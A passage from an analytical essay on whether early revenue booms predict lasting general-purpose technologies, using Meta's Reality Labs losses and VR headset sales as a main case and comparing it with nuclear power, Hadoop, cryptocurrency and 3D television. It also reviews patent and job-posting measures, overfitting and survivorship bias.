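The last column compares Reality Labs' loss with the operating profit of Meta's other division, which runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns nearly all its money from advertising.

| Period | Revenue ($m) | Operating loss ($m) | Loss as a share of the apps' profit |
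|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 501 | 4,503 | 16% |
| 2020 | 1,139 | 6,623 | 17% |
| 2021 | 2,274 | 10,193 | 18% |
| 2022 | 2,159 | 13,717 | 32% |
| 2023 | 1,896 | 16,120 | 26% |
| 2024 | 2,146 | 17,729 | 20% |
| 2025 | 2,207 | 19,193 | 19% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 402 | 4,028 | 15% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 431 | 4,619 | 20% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 443 | 4,130 | 24% |

The figures for 2019 to 2021 come from Meta (2022), the company's first annual results to show Reality Labs separately. Those for 2022 and 2023 come from later Meta results, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from Meta (2026). The figures for the first quarter of 2026 were calculated by subtracting the second-quarter figures from the half-year figures in Meta's results for June 2026, and KultureGeek (2026) reports the third quarter. A $9.9 billion legal charge reduced the apps' profit in that quarter. Without it, the share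 would have been about 15%.

Reality Labs lost $100.9 billion from January 2019 to September 2026. Press totals are lower because they usually start in the last quarter of 2020, the earliest quarter for which Meta published separate figures. For example, TechSpot's total to June 2026 is about $88 billion. From the same starting quarter to September 2026, the total is $91.8 billion. These totals exclude the purchase of Oculus and anything else Facebook spent on VR before 2019.

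Reality Labs' revenue grew 4.5-fold between 2019 and 2021 and then stopped growing, while its costs kept rising. In 2025 its costs were 72% higher than in 2021 and its revenue was 3% lower. A forecast based on the 2021 Christmas quarter, when revenue was $877 million, would have put annual revenue at $3.5 billion, but revenue in 2022 was only $2.2 billion.

Even these revenue figures are a rough guide to what the public bought, because Meta records revenue when retailers order headsets, which may be months before customers buy them. Reality Labs' revenue rose 74% in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta explained that retailers had been stocking up for the holidays, according to UploadVR's *Meta Reality Labs Revenue Up 74% As Retailers Stock Quest 3S* (2025). Revenue in the next quarter, which included the holiday season, was 12% lower than a year earlier.

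The losses also include much more than VR. UploadVR reports that in 2022 more than half of Reality Labs' spending went on research into augmented-reality glasses, which add computer images to the wearer's view and which Meta hadn't yet launched. It argues that much of the "loss" is long-term investment. It's therefore reasonable not to blame the whole $100.9 billion on headsets. But if half of the division's costs since 2019 went on headsets and their software, that would still be $57 billion, about four times the division's total revenue.

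### How many headsets sold, and how many people kept using them

Worldwide shipments of VR and augmented-reality headsets peaked at 11.2 million in 2021, according to TelecomLead's *AR/VR headset market faces 2025 decline before strong rebound in 2026* (2025), which cites the market research firm IDC. IDC (2025) reported that shipments fell for the next two years, then rose by 10% in 2024, when Meta had 74.6% of the market. AllMind's *Apple, Meta ship significantly fewer VR headsets in 2025* says Meta shipped 5.6 million Quests in 2024. These figures imply a market of about 7.5 million headsets in 2024 and 6.8 million in 2023.

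Shipments then fell sharply. In 2025 manufacturers shipped just under 4 million mixed-reality headsets and about 200,000 that offered only VR, according to IDC figures in longform.social (2026). IDC analysts Ubrani and Llamas (2026) put the fall in Quest shipments at 42.3%, and blamed supply problems and weaker demand from people who weren't keen gamers. Counterpoint Research measured a smaller drop of 28% in VR headset shipments in 2025 (*Global XR AR & VR Headsets Model Shipments Tracker*).

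Headset sales fell far short of forecasts. In June 2025, IDC (2025) predicted that shipments would grow by 87% in 2026 and pass the 2021 peak. IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, shipments were down 22.3% from a year earlier for mixed-reality headsets and 37.6% for VR devices. Meta had raised the prices of its Quest 3 and Quest 3S in April because of higher memory chip prices, which probably hurt sales.

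Shipments don't show whether people kept wearing their headsets. The best evidence on that comes from leaked internal Meta documents seen by the *Wall Street Journal*. In October 2022 the newspaper reported that Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, although Meta had originally aimed for 500,000 by the end of the year, and that most visitors didn't come back after their first month. It also reported that more than half of Quest headsets were no longer in use six months after purchase. Meta didn't publish these figures, and they are four years old, so they are weak evidence about owners of newer headsets. But they are consistent with other signs of low use: shipments were already falling, and Meta put Horizon Worlds into maintenance mode in 2026.

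If half of all buyers stop using their headsets within six months, strong Christmas sales can hide the loss of users. Suppose a company sells 10 million headsets in one year and 5 million in each of the next two, and half of each year's buyers quit before the next year begins. After three years it has sold 20 million headsets, but at most 10 million people still use one. Game developers earn money only from those remaining users, so total headset sales make their market look at least twice as big as it is.

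### A parent company instead of customers

Reality Labs has lost $7.40 for every dollar of revenue since 2019. By comparison, Cloudera, the Hadoop vendor, lost about 50 cents for every dollar of revenue between 2014 and 2020. Reality Labs could sustain its losses because it never had to raise money from anyone but Meta. Most young companies that lose money have to go back to investors every year or two, and investors want to see sales.

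Meta did have to explain the losses to its own shareholders. In October 2022 it told them that Reality Labs would lose significantly more in 2023, and that afterwards it would pace the spending so that the whole company's operating income could grow in the long run, Fortune (2022) reported. Because this promise was about the whole company's profit, Meta could keep it even if it sold no more headsets. In 2022 the division's loss equalled 32% of the profit from Meta's apps. In 2025 the loss was 40% bigger but equalled only 19% of that profit, because advertising had become much more profitable.

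Unhappy shareholders couldn't have forced Zuckerberg to stop, either, because he controls most of the votes. In October 2026 Meta worried that his share of the votes might fall to about 53% if he had to sell stock to pay a proposed California tax, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*.

Meta also had a reason to invest that had little to do with what headset buyers wanted. Its apps run on phones whose software Apple and Google control. In its results for 2021, Meta warned that Apple's changes to iPhone software were making it harder to target advertisements and measure their effect. A successful headset would have given Meta a device whose software it controlled, which might have been worth a lot to an advertising company even if the headsets never made a profit.

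A company can sensibly invest in something that will probably fail, so Meta's $100 billion of spending isn't in itself strong evidence that the technology will succeed, even though Meta's managers knew more about it than outsiders did. If a programme costs $100 billion and has a 10% chance of creating a business worth $2 trillion, its expected value is $200 billion, twice its cost, although nine out of ten such programmes would lose everything. Heavy spending by a parent company therefore shows that its managers think the prize is large, but it doesn't show that they think success is likely, still less that customers agree with them.

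A parent company's money can also make the rest of an industry look healthier than it is. Meta funded many large VR games, so some studios earned revenue from Meta rather than from players. Meta cut much of that funding in early 2026, according to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site.

### The change of course in 2026

Android Central's *Meta had a record year in 2025* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Meta laid off 10% of Reality Labs' staff, including most of its in-house game developers. The division had employed roughly 15,000 people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Meta wants to spend more even after it lost $80 billion*, 2026). Zuckerberg said that Reality Labs would invest in smart glasses and other wearables, develop Horizon mainly for phones, and make VR profitable over the coming years.

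Even after the cuts, Meta at first expected Reality Labs to lose about as much in 2026 as in 2025. Android Central concluded that VR had never been the main reason the division was so expensive. In October, Meta (2026) lowered its forecast loss to $18–19 billion for 2026 and around $15 billion for 2027 because it was moving investment to other priorities, "primarily AI". A $15 billion loss would still be almost 50% larger than the loss in 2021, at the height of the boom.

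Zuckerberg told investors that month that Meta would release new VR devices only after a major advance, which ends its regular releases of slightly better headsets. The next device, which Meta calls VR Glasses, weighs about 100 grams and should go on sale in spring 2027 for $1,299.99, more than four times the original price of the Quest 2. ITHome says it is meant for professionals and consumers at the high end of the market. Zuckerberg said he still believed VR was the starting point for everyday glasses that combine the physical and digital worlds, but that Meta would slow this investment and pursue superintelligence first.

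Weak sales were probably only part of the reason for the change. Quest shipments had fallen, but Reality Labs' revenue had been flat since 2021, and for four years Meta had responded by spending more. By 2026 Meta wanted to spend the money on something else. A boom funded by a parent company may end because the company's priorities change, which can happen long after customers have lost interest or before they have had time to develop any.

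### Smart glasses and surgical training

Sales of smart glasses are the best argument that Meta's investment may yet pay off. Counterpoint Research found that shipments of augmented-reality smart glasses grew by 108% in 2025. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said the company had run out of its AI glasses several times that year, and Zuckerberg called them "some of the fastest-growing consumer electronics in history". In October 2026 he said he expected Reality Labs' results to keep improving and move towards profitability.

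So far, growth in sales of AI glasses has at most offset the decline in headsets. Reality Labs' revenue fell by 6% in the third quarter of 2026 even though sales of the glasses grew strongly. Meta doesn't publish separate revenue for the glasses, so outsiders can't tell whether they are close to making money.

It's also doubtful whether the glasses should count as a success for VR. With Hadoop, a fair test was whether the same buyers moved the same jobs to a new product. Someone who buys sunglasses that take photos and answer questions isn't replacing a headset for playing games. Display glasses, which show the wearer a virtual screen, are a closer substitute. IDC, which classes them as extended-reality glasses, found that shipments in that category rose 79.8% in the second quarter of 2026 and made up 46% of the headset market. If people use them to play the games and watch the films they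 once used a headset for, VR's function will have lasted better than the Quest has.

VR may also be more useful at work, especially for training, than you would expect from its sales. In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (2002), Seymour and colleagues randomly assigned sixteen trainee surgeons either to practise on a simulator until they performed as well as experts or to receive only the standard training. Each trainee then did part of a gallbladder removal on a real patient, and surgeons who didn't know the trainee's group assessed a video of the operation. The simulator group worked 29% faster and made an average of 1.2 errors, compared with 7.4 in the other group.

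This is a large effect, though sixteen trainees is a small sample. But the simulator used an ordinary screen and a pair of surgical handles, and the study appeared 12 years before Facebook bought Oculus. It shows that practising in a simulation can help surgeons, but not whether a headset would help more. Headsets have a similar appeal for industrial training, because workers can rehearse dangerous repairs safely and few people mind wearing a headset for half an hour.

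Uses like these could be valuable while earning manufacturers very little. A hospital with 50 trainees might share five headsets, which would cost $6,500 at the price of Meta's new model. Avoiding one serious surgical error could be worth more than that. But after ten years on the market, VR is still mainly a product for gamers, so it hasn't become a general-purpose technology. It may well last as an industry of about its current size. Unlike 3D television, VR could have become something bigger, because its makers expected businesses to use it for work.

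### The five measures

1. **Peak revenue or orders.** Reality Labs' recognised revenue of $2.27 billion in 2021, which includes software and some smart glasses. Its spending peaked later and much higher, at $21.4 billion in 2025.
2. **Share of GDP.** About 0.01% of American GDP for the revenue and 0.07% for the spending, although Meta sells headsets in many countries.
3. **Growth in the three years before the peak.** Revenue grew by about 113% a year between 2019 and 2021. Meta hasn't published figures for earlier years.
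4. **Who paid, and from what money.** Households bought most of the headsets, mainly to play games. They and other customers covered about 12% of Reality Labs' costs between 2019 and September 2026, and Meta paid the rest, largely from its advertising profits.
5. **What remained ten years later.** This entry is provisional, since the ten years run to 2031. By 2025 headset shipments were more than 60% below their 2021 peak. Meta was still selling the Quest in late 2026, but it had closed most of its game studios and was moving money to smart glasses and AI.

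## Features that separate lasting revenue from passing revenue

Reactor orders were visibly growing fast in 1973, as were headset sales in 2021, but nobody could tell from that growth how either boom would end. Comparing the cases can help show whether other features of the revenue would have been more informative.

| Case | Peak revenue or orders | Share of GDP | Growth before the peak | Who paid | What remained ten years later |
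|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 42 reactors ordered in 1973, about $25bn | 1.7% (US) | Orders tripled in three years | Utilities, which recovered the cost through regulated prices | 81 reactors and 12.7% of US electricity, but no new orders |
| Expert systems and Lisp machines | $74m (1985) and $200m (1986) | Under 0.03% (US) | Roughly doubling every year | Corporate pilot budgets and the Defense Department | A few small software firms |
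| Hadoop | Cloudera, $869m in 2020 | 0.004% (US) | 11% a year | Companies and public bodies, with shareholders covering losses | Provisional: Cloudera survives, and most growth went to the cloud |
| Cryptocurrency | Coinbase, $7.8bn in 2021; miners, about $15bn | 0.03% (US); 0.015% (world) | Coinbase grew fifteenfold in two years | Small investors, out of savings | Provisional: Coinbase earns about 60% of its 2021 rate |
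| 3D television | 45m sets in 2013, $30–37bn | 0.04–0.05% (world) | Twentyfold in three years | Households that wanted a television | Very little |
| VR headsets | Reality Labs, $2.27bn in 2021 | 0.01% (US) | 4.5-fold in two years | Households, with Meta covering most costs | Provisional: shipments down more than 60% by 2025 |

The size of early revenue doesn't separate the technologies that lasted from those that didn't. Reactor orders were by far the largest relative to the economy and led to a lasting industry, but 3D televisions, which took a larger share of world GDP than bitcoin mining, almost disappeared. Growth doesn't separate them either, because every case was chosen for its fast growth. Hadoop's 11% looks low only because Cloudera's revenue peaked three years after the height of the boom.

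### Seven features at the height of the boom

Seven features of early revenue seem likely to matter:

1. Buyers pay out of what the product earns, saves or is worth to them, and not out of speculation, subsidies or a parent company's profits.
2. The same buyers keep paying.
3. The revenue comes from use, and not from orders, pilot projects or products that sit in a cupboard.
4. The unit price falls as output grows.
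5. Buyers come from many industries.
6. Buyers spend heavily on complements, the other things they need to make the product useful, such as skilled staff.
7. Revenue doesn't follow the price of an asset.

The table scores each case by what an observer could have known at the date given. A question mark means the opposite score would also be reasonable. Hadoop's date is 2017, the height of its boom.

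| Case and date | Own gains | Repeat | Use | Cheaper | Many industries | Complements | No asset price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1973 | no | no? | no | no | no | no? | yes |
| Expert systems and Lisp machines, 1986 | no | no | no | no? | yes | yes | yes |
| Hadoop, 2017 | yes? | yes | yes? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cryptocurrency, 2021 | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
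| 3D television, 2013 | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| VR headsets, 2021 | no | no? | no? | yes | no | no? | yes |
| Electric power, 1890s | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes? | yes |
| Computers, mid-1950s | no? | yes | yes | yes | no? | yes | yes |
| Commercial internet, late 1990s | yes? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no? |

Nuclear power scores worst on the features of lasting revenue. Regulation protected utilities from the consequences of their mistakes, nearly all the money was in orders, and utilities' estimates of the cost per kilowatt had roughly doubled since 1970. Hadoop has every feature, though some of its scores are doubtful because some projects never entered production. Companies in many industries were renewing subscriptions, hiring engineers and buying hardware, while the vendors discounted their prices.

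Cryptocurrency traders repeatedly paid fees for actual trades, so exchange revenue meets the criteria of repeat purchase and use. 3D television and VR have the same scores as each other. By 2013, the BBC and ESPN had found that few people watched in 3D. There was less evidence on headsets in 2021, because the leaked figures on how many owners had stopped using them didn't appear until 2022.

The last three rows are rougher than the others, because they rest on the general history of each industry and not on company accounts.

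Early electricity mostly lit streets and ran street railways, according to *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022). Street railways could pay for electricity out of fares, and they also needed motors and new cars. But few other industries were buying electricity yet, and factories had hardly begun the reorganisation that later raised productivity.

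**Computers.** Government agencies, including the armed forces, were important early buyers. Many customers rented their machines by the month and had to hire programmers to use them. Computer prices then fell sharply for decades, and *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2003) describes the fall in information technology prices as "precipitous".

Households and firms in most industries paid every month for access to the commercial internet, and bought computers and software to use it. But much of the spending on advertising and equipment came from start-ups that relied on shareholders' money, so part of the revenue rose and fell with technology share prices.

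### The features that fail

Having buyers in many industries is one of two features that do not separate lasting revenue from passing revenue. One of the three successes had such a range of buyers, as did two of the six other booms, which is the same proportion. Breadth is part of the definition of a general-purpose technology, but it tends to come late. A forecaster who required it would have rejected electric power in the 1890s and probably computers in the 1950s.

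Independence from an asset price also fails to separate lasting revenue from passing revenue, since five of the six other booms had it and only two of the three successes did. Dependence on an asset price is still a good reason to distrust cryptocurrency revenue, but most passing booms don't have that weakness.

A falling price is also a poor guide to whether revenue will last. Prices fell for all three successes, but also for Hadoop, 3D television and VR. Consumer electronics usually get cheaper whether or not anyone finds an important use for them, and a seller can cut prices at its shareholders' expense.

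Payment out of the buyer's own gains is the rarest feature among the other booms. Only Hadoop has it, and that score is doubtful. But computers probably lacked it too, which weakens it as a test of lasting revenue. Defence money helped pay for the first computers and later for Lisp machines. Ruttan (2008) infers from the theory of general-purpose technologies that sustained growth needs public investment in developing them. Government money is therefore a poor sign of current demand from ordinary customers, but it doesn't rule out later demand.

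That leaves repeat purchase, use and spending on complements. All three successes had each of them, but only two of the other six booms did. Repeat purchase and use have matching scores in all nine cases, presumably because people who keep paying for something are usually using it, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

### Searching for general-purpose technologies in patents

Economists have tried to avoid this kind of hand scoring by looking for general-purpose technologies in large data sets. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, started with about three million American patents granted between 1967 and 1999. When a patent cites an older one, it acknowledges earlier knowledge on which it builds. They reasoned that if an invention is general, patents in many different fields will cite it. For patent *i*, let *s* be the share of its citations that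 come from each field *j*. Its generality is

$$G_i = 1 - \sum_j s_{ij}^2$$

A patent's generality is zero if all the citations it receives come from one field. If it receives ten citations, five from chemistry, three from optics and two from medicine, its generality is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. A patent with few citations can't have reached many fields, which biases the figure downwards, so researchers multiply it by *N*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of citations. This gives 0.69 in the example.

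Hall and Trajtenberg applied this and several other measures to the 780 most-cited patents. They also looked at how often later patents cited the citing patents, and at how fast patenting grew in the fields involved. Most of the patents at the extremes of several measures were in computing and communications, and the most important ones underlay internet transactions and object-oriented software, which is built from reusable parts.

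That is a sensible answer, but the method might not have produced it in time to be useful. Citations take years to accumulate, and Hall and Trajtenberg's averages are already unreliable for patents from the mid-1990s because later inventors had had too little time to cite them. The fields also differ in breadth. The American patent office puts inorganic chemistry in one class and splits optics into several, so an optical invention can look more general than a chemical one. According to a later review that Goldfarb and colleagues quote, the separate measures contradict one another and it isn't obvious how to combine them.

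In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used similar measures to test whether electricity, the most famous example, was a general-purpose technology. They counted citations made between 1976 and 2002 to 1920s patents owned by publicly traded companies. The electrical patents scored lower on generality than the others, received fewer citations each and were cited sooner. All three results were the opposite of what one would expect of a general-purpose technology, and Moser and Nicholas rejected the idea that electricity was one.

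Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, think the test measured the wrong thing. Inventors of vacuum cleaners and televisions depended on electricity but had no legal reason to cite a patent for it. Much of the work of rearranging factories around electric motors involved no patents. Many of the chemical inventions that scored well also needed electricity. One of the most general patents on the list was for an electric contact, which counted as chemistry because the inventor had found a better alloy. The study also left out computers and communications for lack of data.

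These are strong objections, though Bekar and colleagues have a stake in the matter because two of their earlier works list electricity as a general-purpose technology. They go too far in arguing that a failure to find evidence can never show that a technology isn't general-purpose, since no boom could then count as a clear failure. Elsewhere they accept a milder position, that the claim that a technology is general-purpose becomes dubious if nobody can find the expected characteristics.

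Other researchers haven't settled the question. Petralia (2018) called the evidence inconclusive, since either no technology meets the theoretical criteria or the usual measures are a poor way to find one. His own patent measures, in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017), show electricity meeting the criteria. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturing productivity in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no generalised boost from the spread of electric power. The "success" label in the scoring table is therefore less certain than it looks, because economists can still dispute electricity after a century.

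### Job postings as an early signal

Goldfarb and colleagues wanted a test that would work while a technology is still young. Companies advertise for people with a skill well before they patent anything that depends on it, so they used 202 million American job postings from January 2010 to October 2019. They took 21 technologies from the "hype cycle" lists that the consultancy Gartner publishes, and measured four things:

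- how evenly postings that mention the technology are spread across industries
- how many of those postings are for research jobs
- what share of the postings are for research jobs
- how evenly the research postings are spread across industries

They measured evenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every industry has the same share and 1 if a single industry has everything, so lower figures mean wider use. These are some of their results for 2019, with machine learning in 2010 for comparison.

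| Technology | Gini, all postings | Research postings | Research share | Gini, research postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 0.55 | 6,354 | 1.6% | 0.74 |
| Cloud computing | 0.62 | 11,274 | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| Big data | 0.63 | 12,540 | 4.9% | 0.64 |
| Machine learning | 0.65 | 19,772 | 13.0% | 0.60 |
| Blockchain | 0.77 | 524 | 3.3% | 0.89 |
| Virtual reality | 0.85 | 1,075 | 8.1% | 0.90 |
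| Machine learning, 2010 | 0.78 | 989 | 13.6% | 0.86 |

Machine learning did best overall. Big data, data science and three other data skills often appeared in the same job postings as machine learning, and Goldfarb and colleagues concluded that the group was relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology. They then used machine learning to represent the group in a ranking with 15 other technologies. Virtual reality came 12th for spread across industries and 10th for spread of research. Blockchain, the record-keeping method behind cryptocurrencies, came 9th on both.

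These figures date from 2019, two years before VR and cryptocurrency revenue peaked. Anyone who ranked the technologies then would have had reason to doubt both booms, and would so far have been right. Two cases aren't many, but they make a fairer test than scoring old booms by hand, because nobody knew in 2019 how VR and cryptocurrency would turn out.

The method has limits that its inventors mostly acknowledge. It ranks technologies against one another but sets no threshold for calling one general-purpose. A company may also list a skill to look modern, and people in research jobs may use a technology without improving it, as most biologists do with microscopes. The measures predicted the number of patents five years later, even after allowing for earlier patenting, but were less closely linked to the number of fields those patents covered. Most importantly, machine learning would have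 looked unpromising in 2010, so a poor early score can't rule a technology out.

Big data skills were spreading through many industries even as Hadoop's vendors ran into trouble. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research finding that when a technology has many uses, much of the profit tends to go to firms that own its complements. In Hadoop's case, cloud companies owned one such complement, the computers. A technology can therefore become general-purpose without bringing lasting revenue to the firms that first sold it.

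### Field's objection to the concept

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a coherent category. In a 2011 work that Bekar and colleagues quote, he points out that the cotton gin, which had one purpose, arguably had large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and made little difference. He also asks whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing are similar enough to teach a common lesson.

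Bekar and colleagues answer with a stricter definition. They require that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes, in addition to wide use, steady improvement and follow-on inventions. This excludes the pen, because a pencil or ballpoint will usually do. They accept that the boundary is a matter of degree, but say the same is true of many useful categories. Economists talk about monopolies and competitive markets, for example, even though an industry can have anywhere from one firm to thousands.

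This deals with the pen but not really with the cotton gin. Bekar and colleagues agree that technologies that aren't general-purpose can have some of the same effects, and they classify lasers as general-purpose even though lasers never disrupted the wider economy. The label is therefore neither necessary for large effects nor sufficient for disruptive ones. Asking directly about productivity is a better way to judge whether a boom will change the economy.

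The stricter definition is also hard to apply early. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer clearly wasn't a general-purpose technology in 1950 but clearly was by 1990, and that its rise, like the internet's, was a surprise. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the same potential, but engineers haven't made them efficient enough for widespread use.

### Seven features, nine cases

With so many features and so few cases, it's easy to overfit, which means finding a rule that fits past cases but doesn't predict new ones. For example, this rule sorts all nine cases in the scoring table correctly: a technology will become general-purpose if buyers keep paying and the price is falling, unless it has both buyers in many industries and revenue that doesn't follow an asset price. The exception is there only to exclude Hadoop, and it makes no sense because it counts two apparent strengths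 against a technology.

Rules like this can arise by chance. Suppose every score in the table were a coin toss, and a forecaster tried every rule that combines two features, such as "repeat purchase and a falling price" or "repeat purchase without a falling price". There are 21 pairs of features and four such rules for each pair, which makes 84 rules. A rule sorts the cases perfectly if all three successes satisfy it, each with a probability of 1/4, and all six other booms don't, each with a probability of 3/4. The expected number of perfect rules is

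$$84 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^6 \approx 0.23$$

Rules that combine three features raise this to about 0.48. A forecaster who keeps trying more complicated rules will eventually find one that seems to work, even if the scores are meaningless.

The actual scores are somewhat better than chance, which would put about one feature in seven in all three successes, whereas four were present in all three. But the features weren't chosen at random. Anyone who draws up such a list already knows that cryptocurrency revenue followed the price of bitcoin and that expert systems got stuck at the pilot stage. That knowledge can also easily influence how they score doubtful cases.

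The result also depends on which cases count as successes, and two of them, Hadoop and nuclear energy, could reasonably be classified differently. The work Hadoop did belongs to a group of data technologies that Goldfarb and colleagues think are relatively likely to be general-purpose. According to the encyclopedia article *General purpose technology*, Vernon Ruttan, who wrote the 2008 paper on public investment, counted nuclear energy among six general-purpose technologies in a book on military procurement. Bekar and colleagues' definition counts against including it, because electricity from coal is a very close substitute for electricity from a reactor. The table shows how many cases in each group have each feature, first as scored and then with one case moved.

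| Feature | As scored: successes / others | Hadoop a success | Nuclear power a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own gains | 2 of 3 / 1 of 6 | 3 of 4 / 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 / 1 of 5 |
| Repeat | 3 of 3 / 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 / 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 / 2 of 5 |
| Use | 3 of 3 / 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 / 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 / 2 of 5 |
| Cheaper | 3 of 3 / 3 of 6 | 4 of 4 / 2 of 5 | 3 of 4 / 3 of 5 |
| Many industries | 1 of 3 / 2 of 6 | 2 of 4 / 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 / 2 of 5 |
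| Complements | 3 of 3 / 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 / 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 / 2 of 5 |
| No asset price | 2 of 3 / 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 / 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 / 4 of 5 |

If Hadoop counts as a success, the combination of repeat purchase and a falling price classifies every case correctly. If nuclear power counts as a success instead, every feature is missing from at least one success, so a forecaster could no longer treat any of them as necessary.

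Nuclear power became a lasting industry, so it belongs with the successes when the question is whether revenue will last, rather than whether the technology will become general-purpose. Its poor scores may be because the boom and the lasting industry had different sources of revenue. Manufacturers earned money from reactor orders, which dried up, while utilities earn money from electricity, which customers use and pay for every month. On this view, the features work if one scores the revenue one wants to predict. That is plausible, but it is also an explanation devised after the case had contradicted the features, which is how overfitting usually happens.

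If Hadoop counts as a success, four other pairs of features sort the cases as well as the simple rule does, including "repeat purchase and spending on complements". But these rules can give different results for new technologies. For example, if customers renew their subscriptions and hire staff to use a product while its price is rising, the product passes the rule based on repeat purchase and complements but fails the simple rule. To choose between the rules, researchers would need to score booms that weren't used to select the features, preferably without knowing how those booms ended.

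## How often a revenue boom leads to a general-purpose technology

The six booms from nuclear power to VR headsets can't show how often a boom leads to a general-purpose technology. None of them did, but people study these cases because the results were disappointing, so a base rate of zero would only reflect the choice of cases. Lists of great inventions have the opposite fault. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, compare such lists to studying the diet of champion racehorses. The champions may all have eaten mostly oats and grain, but so may the horses that finished last. (This is Brent Goldfarb, not the Goldfarb of the job-postings study.)

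### Correcting for forgotten failures

Some invented numbers show how far survivorship bias can inflate a base rate. Suppose a forecaster remembers ten revenue booms, six of which led to general-purpose technologies, and then finds 40 forgotten ones in old trade journals that led to nothing much. The base rate falls from 60% to 12%:

$$\frac{6}{10} = 60\% \qquad\qquad \frac{6}{10+40} = 12\%$$

The correction doesn't change the number of successes, because people rarely forget a technology that most industries use. It depends entirely on the number of forgotten failures, which is the hardest number to find. If there were 90 forgotten failures instead of 40, the base rate would be 6%.

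A proper count needs four decisions, and the forecaster should make them before looking at any outcomes:

1. **An entry rule that uses only information available during the boom.** For example, a product might qualify if its sales doubled within three years and reached 0.1% of GDP. "Important new technologies" wouldn't work as a rule, because importance only becomes clear later.
2. **A source that records failures.** Factory censuses, trade directories and lists of newly registered companies include products that later disappeared. Histories of technology mostly leave them out.
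3. **An outcome rule.** The forecaster has to say which rung counts as success and what evidence would establish it.
4. **A fixed waiting time.** Every boom gets the same number of years to succeed, and the forecaster sets aside any boom too recent to have had them.

Nobody seems to have published a count of revenue booms that meets all four conditions. Several collections meet some of them.

### Samples of major innovations

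Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, taken from research on long waves in the economy. They wanted innovations with and without speculation so that they could compare the two. For each one, they read old newspapers and histories, and reconstructed share prices where they could. They found a boom and bust in radio, milder ones in television and the telephone, and none in insulin, despite its dramatic effect on children's health. They then tested their explanation on 30 later technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery.

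Goldfarb and Kirsch started with innovations that other scholars already considered major and asked which of them attracted speculators. Their work is careful, but it doesn't show how many booms turn out to involve a major innovation, which is what a forecaster needs to know during a boom. It also concerns share prices rather than revenue.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* has the same limitation. It covers 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000 and finds bubbles in the shares of the companies behind 73% of them. The sample depends heavily on the definition of "major", since an earlier version, *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2014), covered only 16.

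Although 73% of major innovations had bubbles, the share of bubbles that involve a major innovation also depends on how often minor innovations have them, which is unknown. Suppose there are 20 minor innovations for every major one, and 10% of the minor ones have bubbles. Among 100 major and 2,000 minor innovations, there would be 73 + 200 = 273 bubbles, and 27% of them would involve a major innovation. If only 2% of minor innovations had bubbles, the share would be 73 out of 113, or 65%.

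*The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) used a method that could record more failures. The researchers searched patents, job postings and companies' earnings calls for phrases associated with new technologies, then tracked the related jobs. An online summary, which warns that it may contain errors, gives the title as *The Diffusion of Disruptive Technologies* and the sample as 1,286 technologies developed since 1976. The method is a promising starting point because a phrase can appear in a patent long before anyone knows whether the technology will matter. But the study tracks where the jobs went, not which technologies had revenue booms, and it could easily miss technologies that companies never discussed or hired for.

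Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list of general-purpose technologies at least identifies the successes. The full version has 24 entries spanning about ten thousand years, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Some entries, such as mass production, are ways of organising work that no vendor sold, so they could not have a revenue boom. Nanotechnology's inclusion was largely a forecast. Five of the modern entries clearly had revenue booms: railways, electricity, motor vehicles, computers and the internet. Aircraft are a doubtful sixth, because their boom in the late 1920s was mostly in shares rather than revenue. Goldfarb and Kirsch count 127 share offerings by aviation companies after Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic.

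### Old hype cycles

Gartner's annual "hype cycle" charts, from which the job-postings study took its technologies, are another possible source. On these charts, a technology rises to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a trough of disillusionment, and then gradually comes into use. The old charts are useful because Gartner chose the entries before anyone knew how they would turn out.

In 2016, venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed every hype cycle chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016, according to Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). TechRecipe reports that the charts contained more than 200 technologies, of which only a few, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, had grown. Many died out. The charts also missed some major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream, according to *Worth Reading* (2020), so the charts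 are an incomplete record of successes.

Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", as quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. He thinks people believe in the cycle because they remember the early excitement about technologies they use today, which is another case of survivorship bias.

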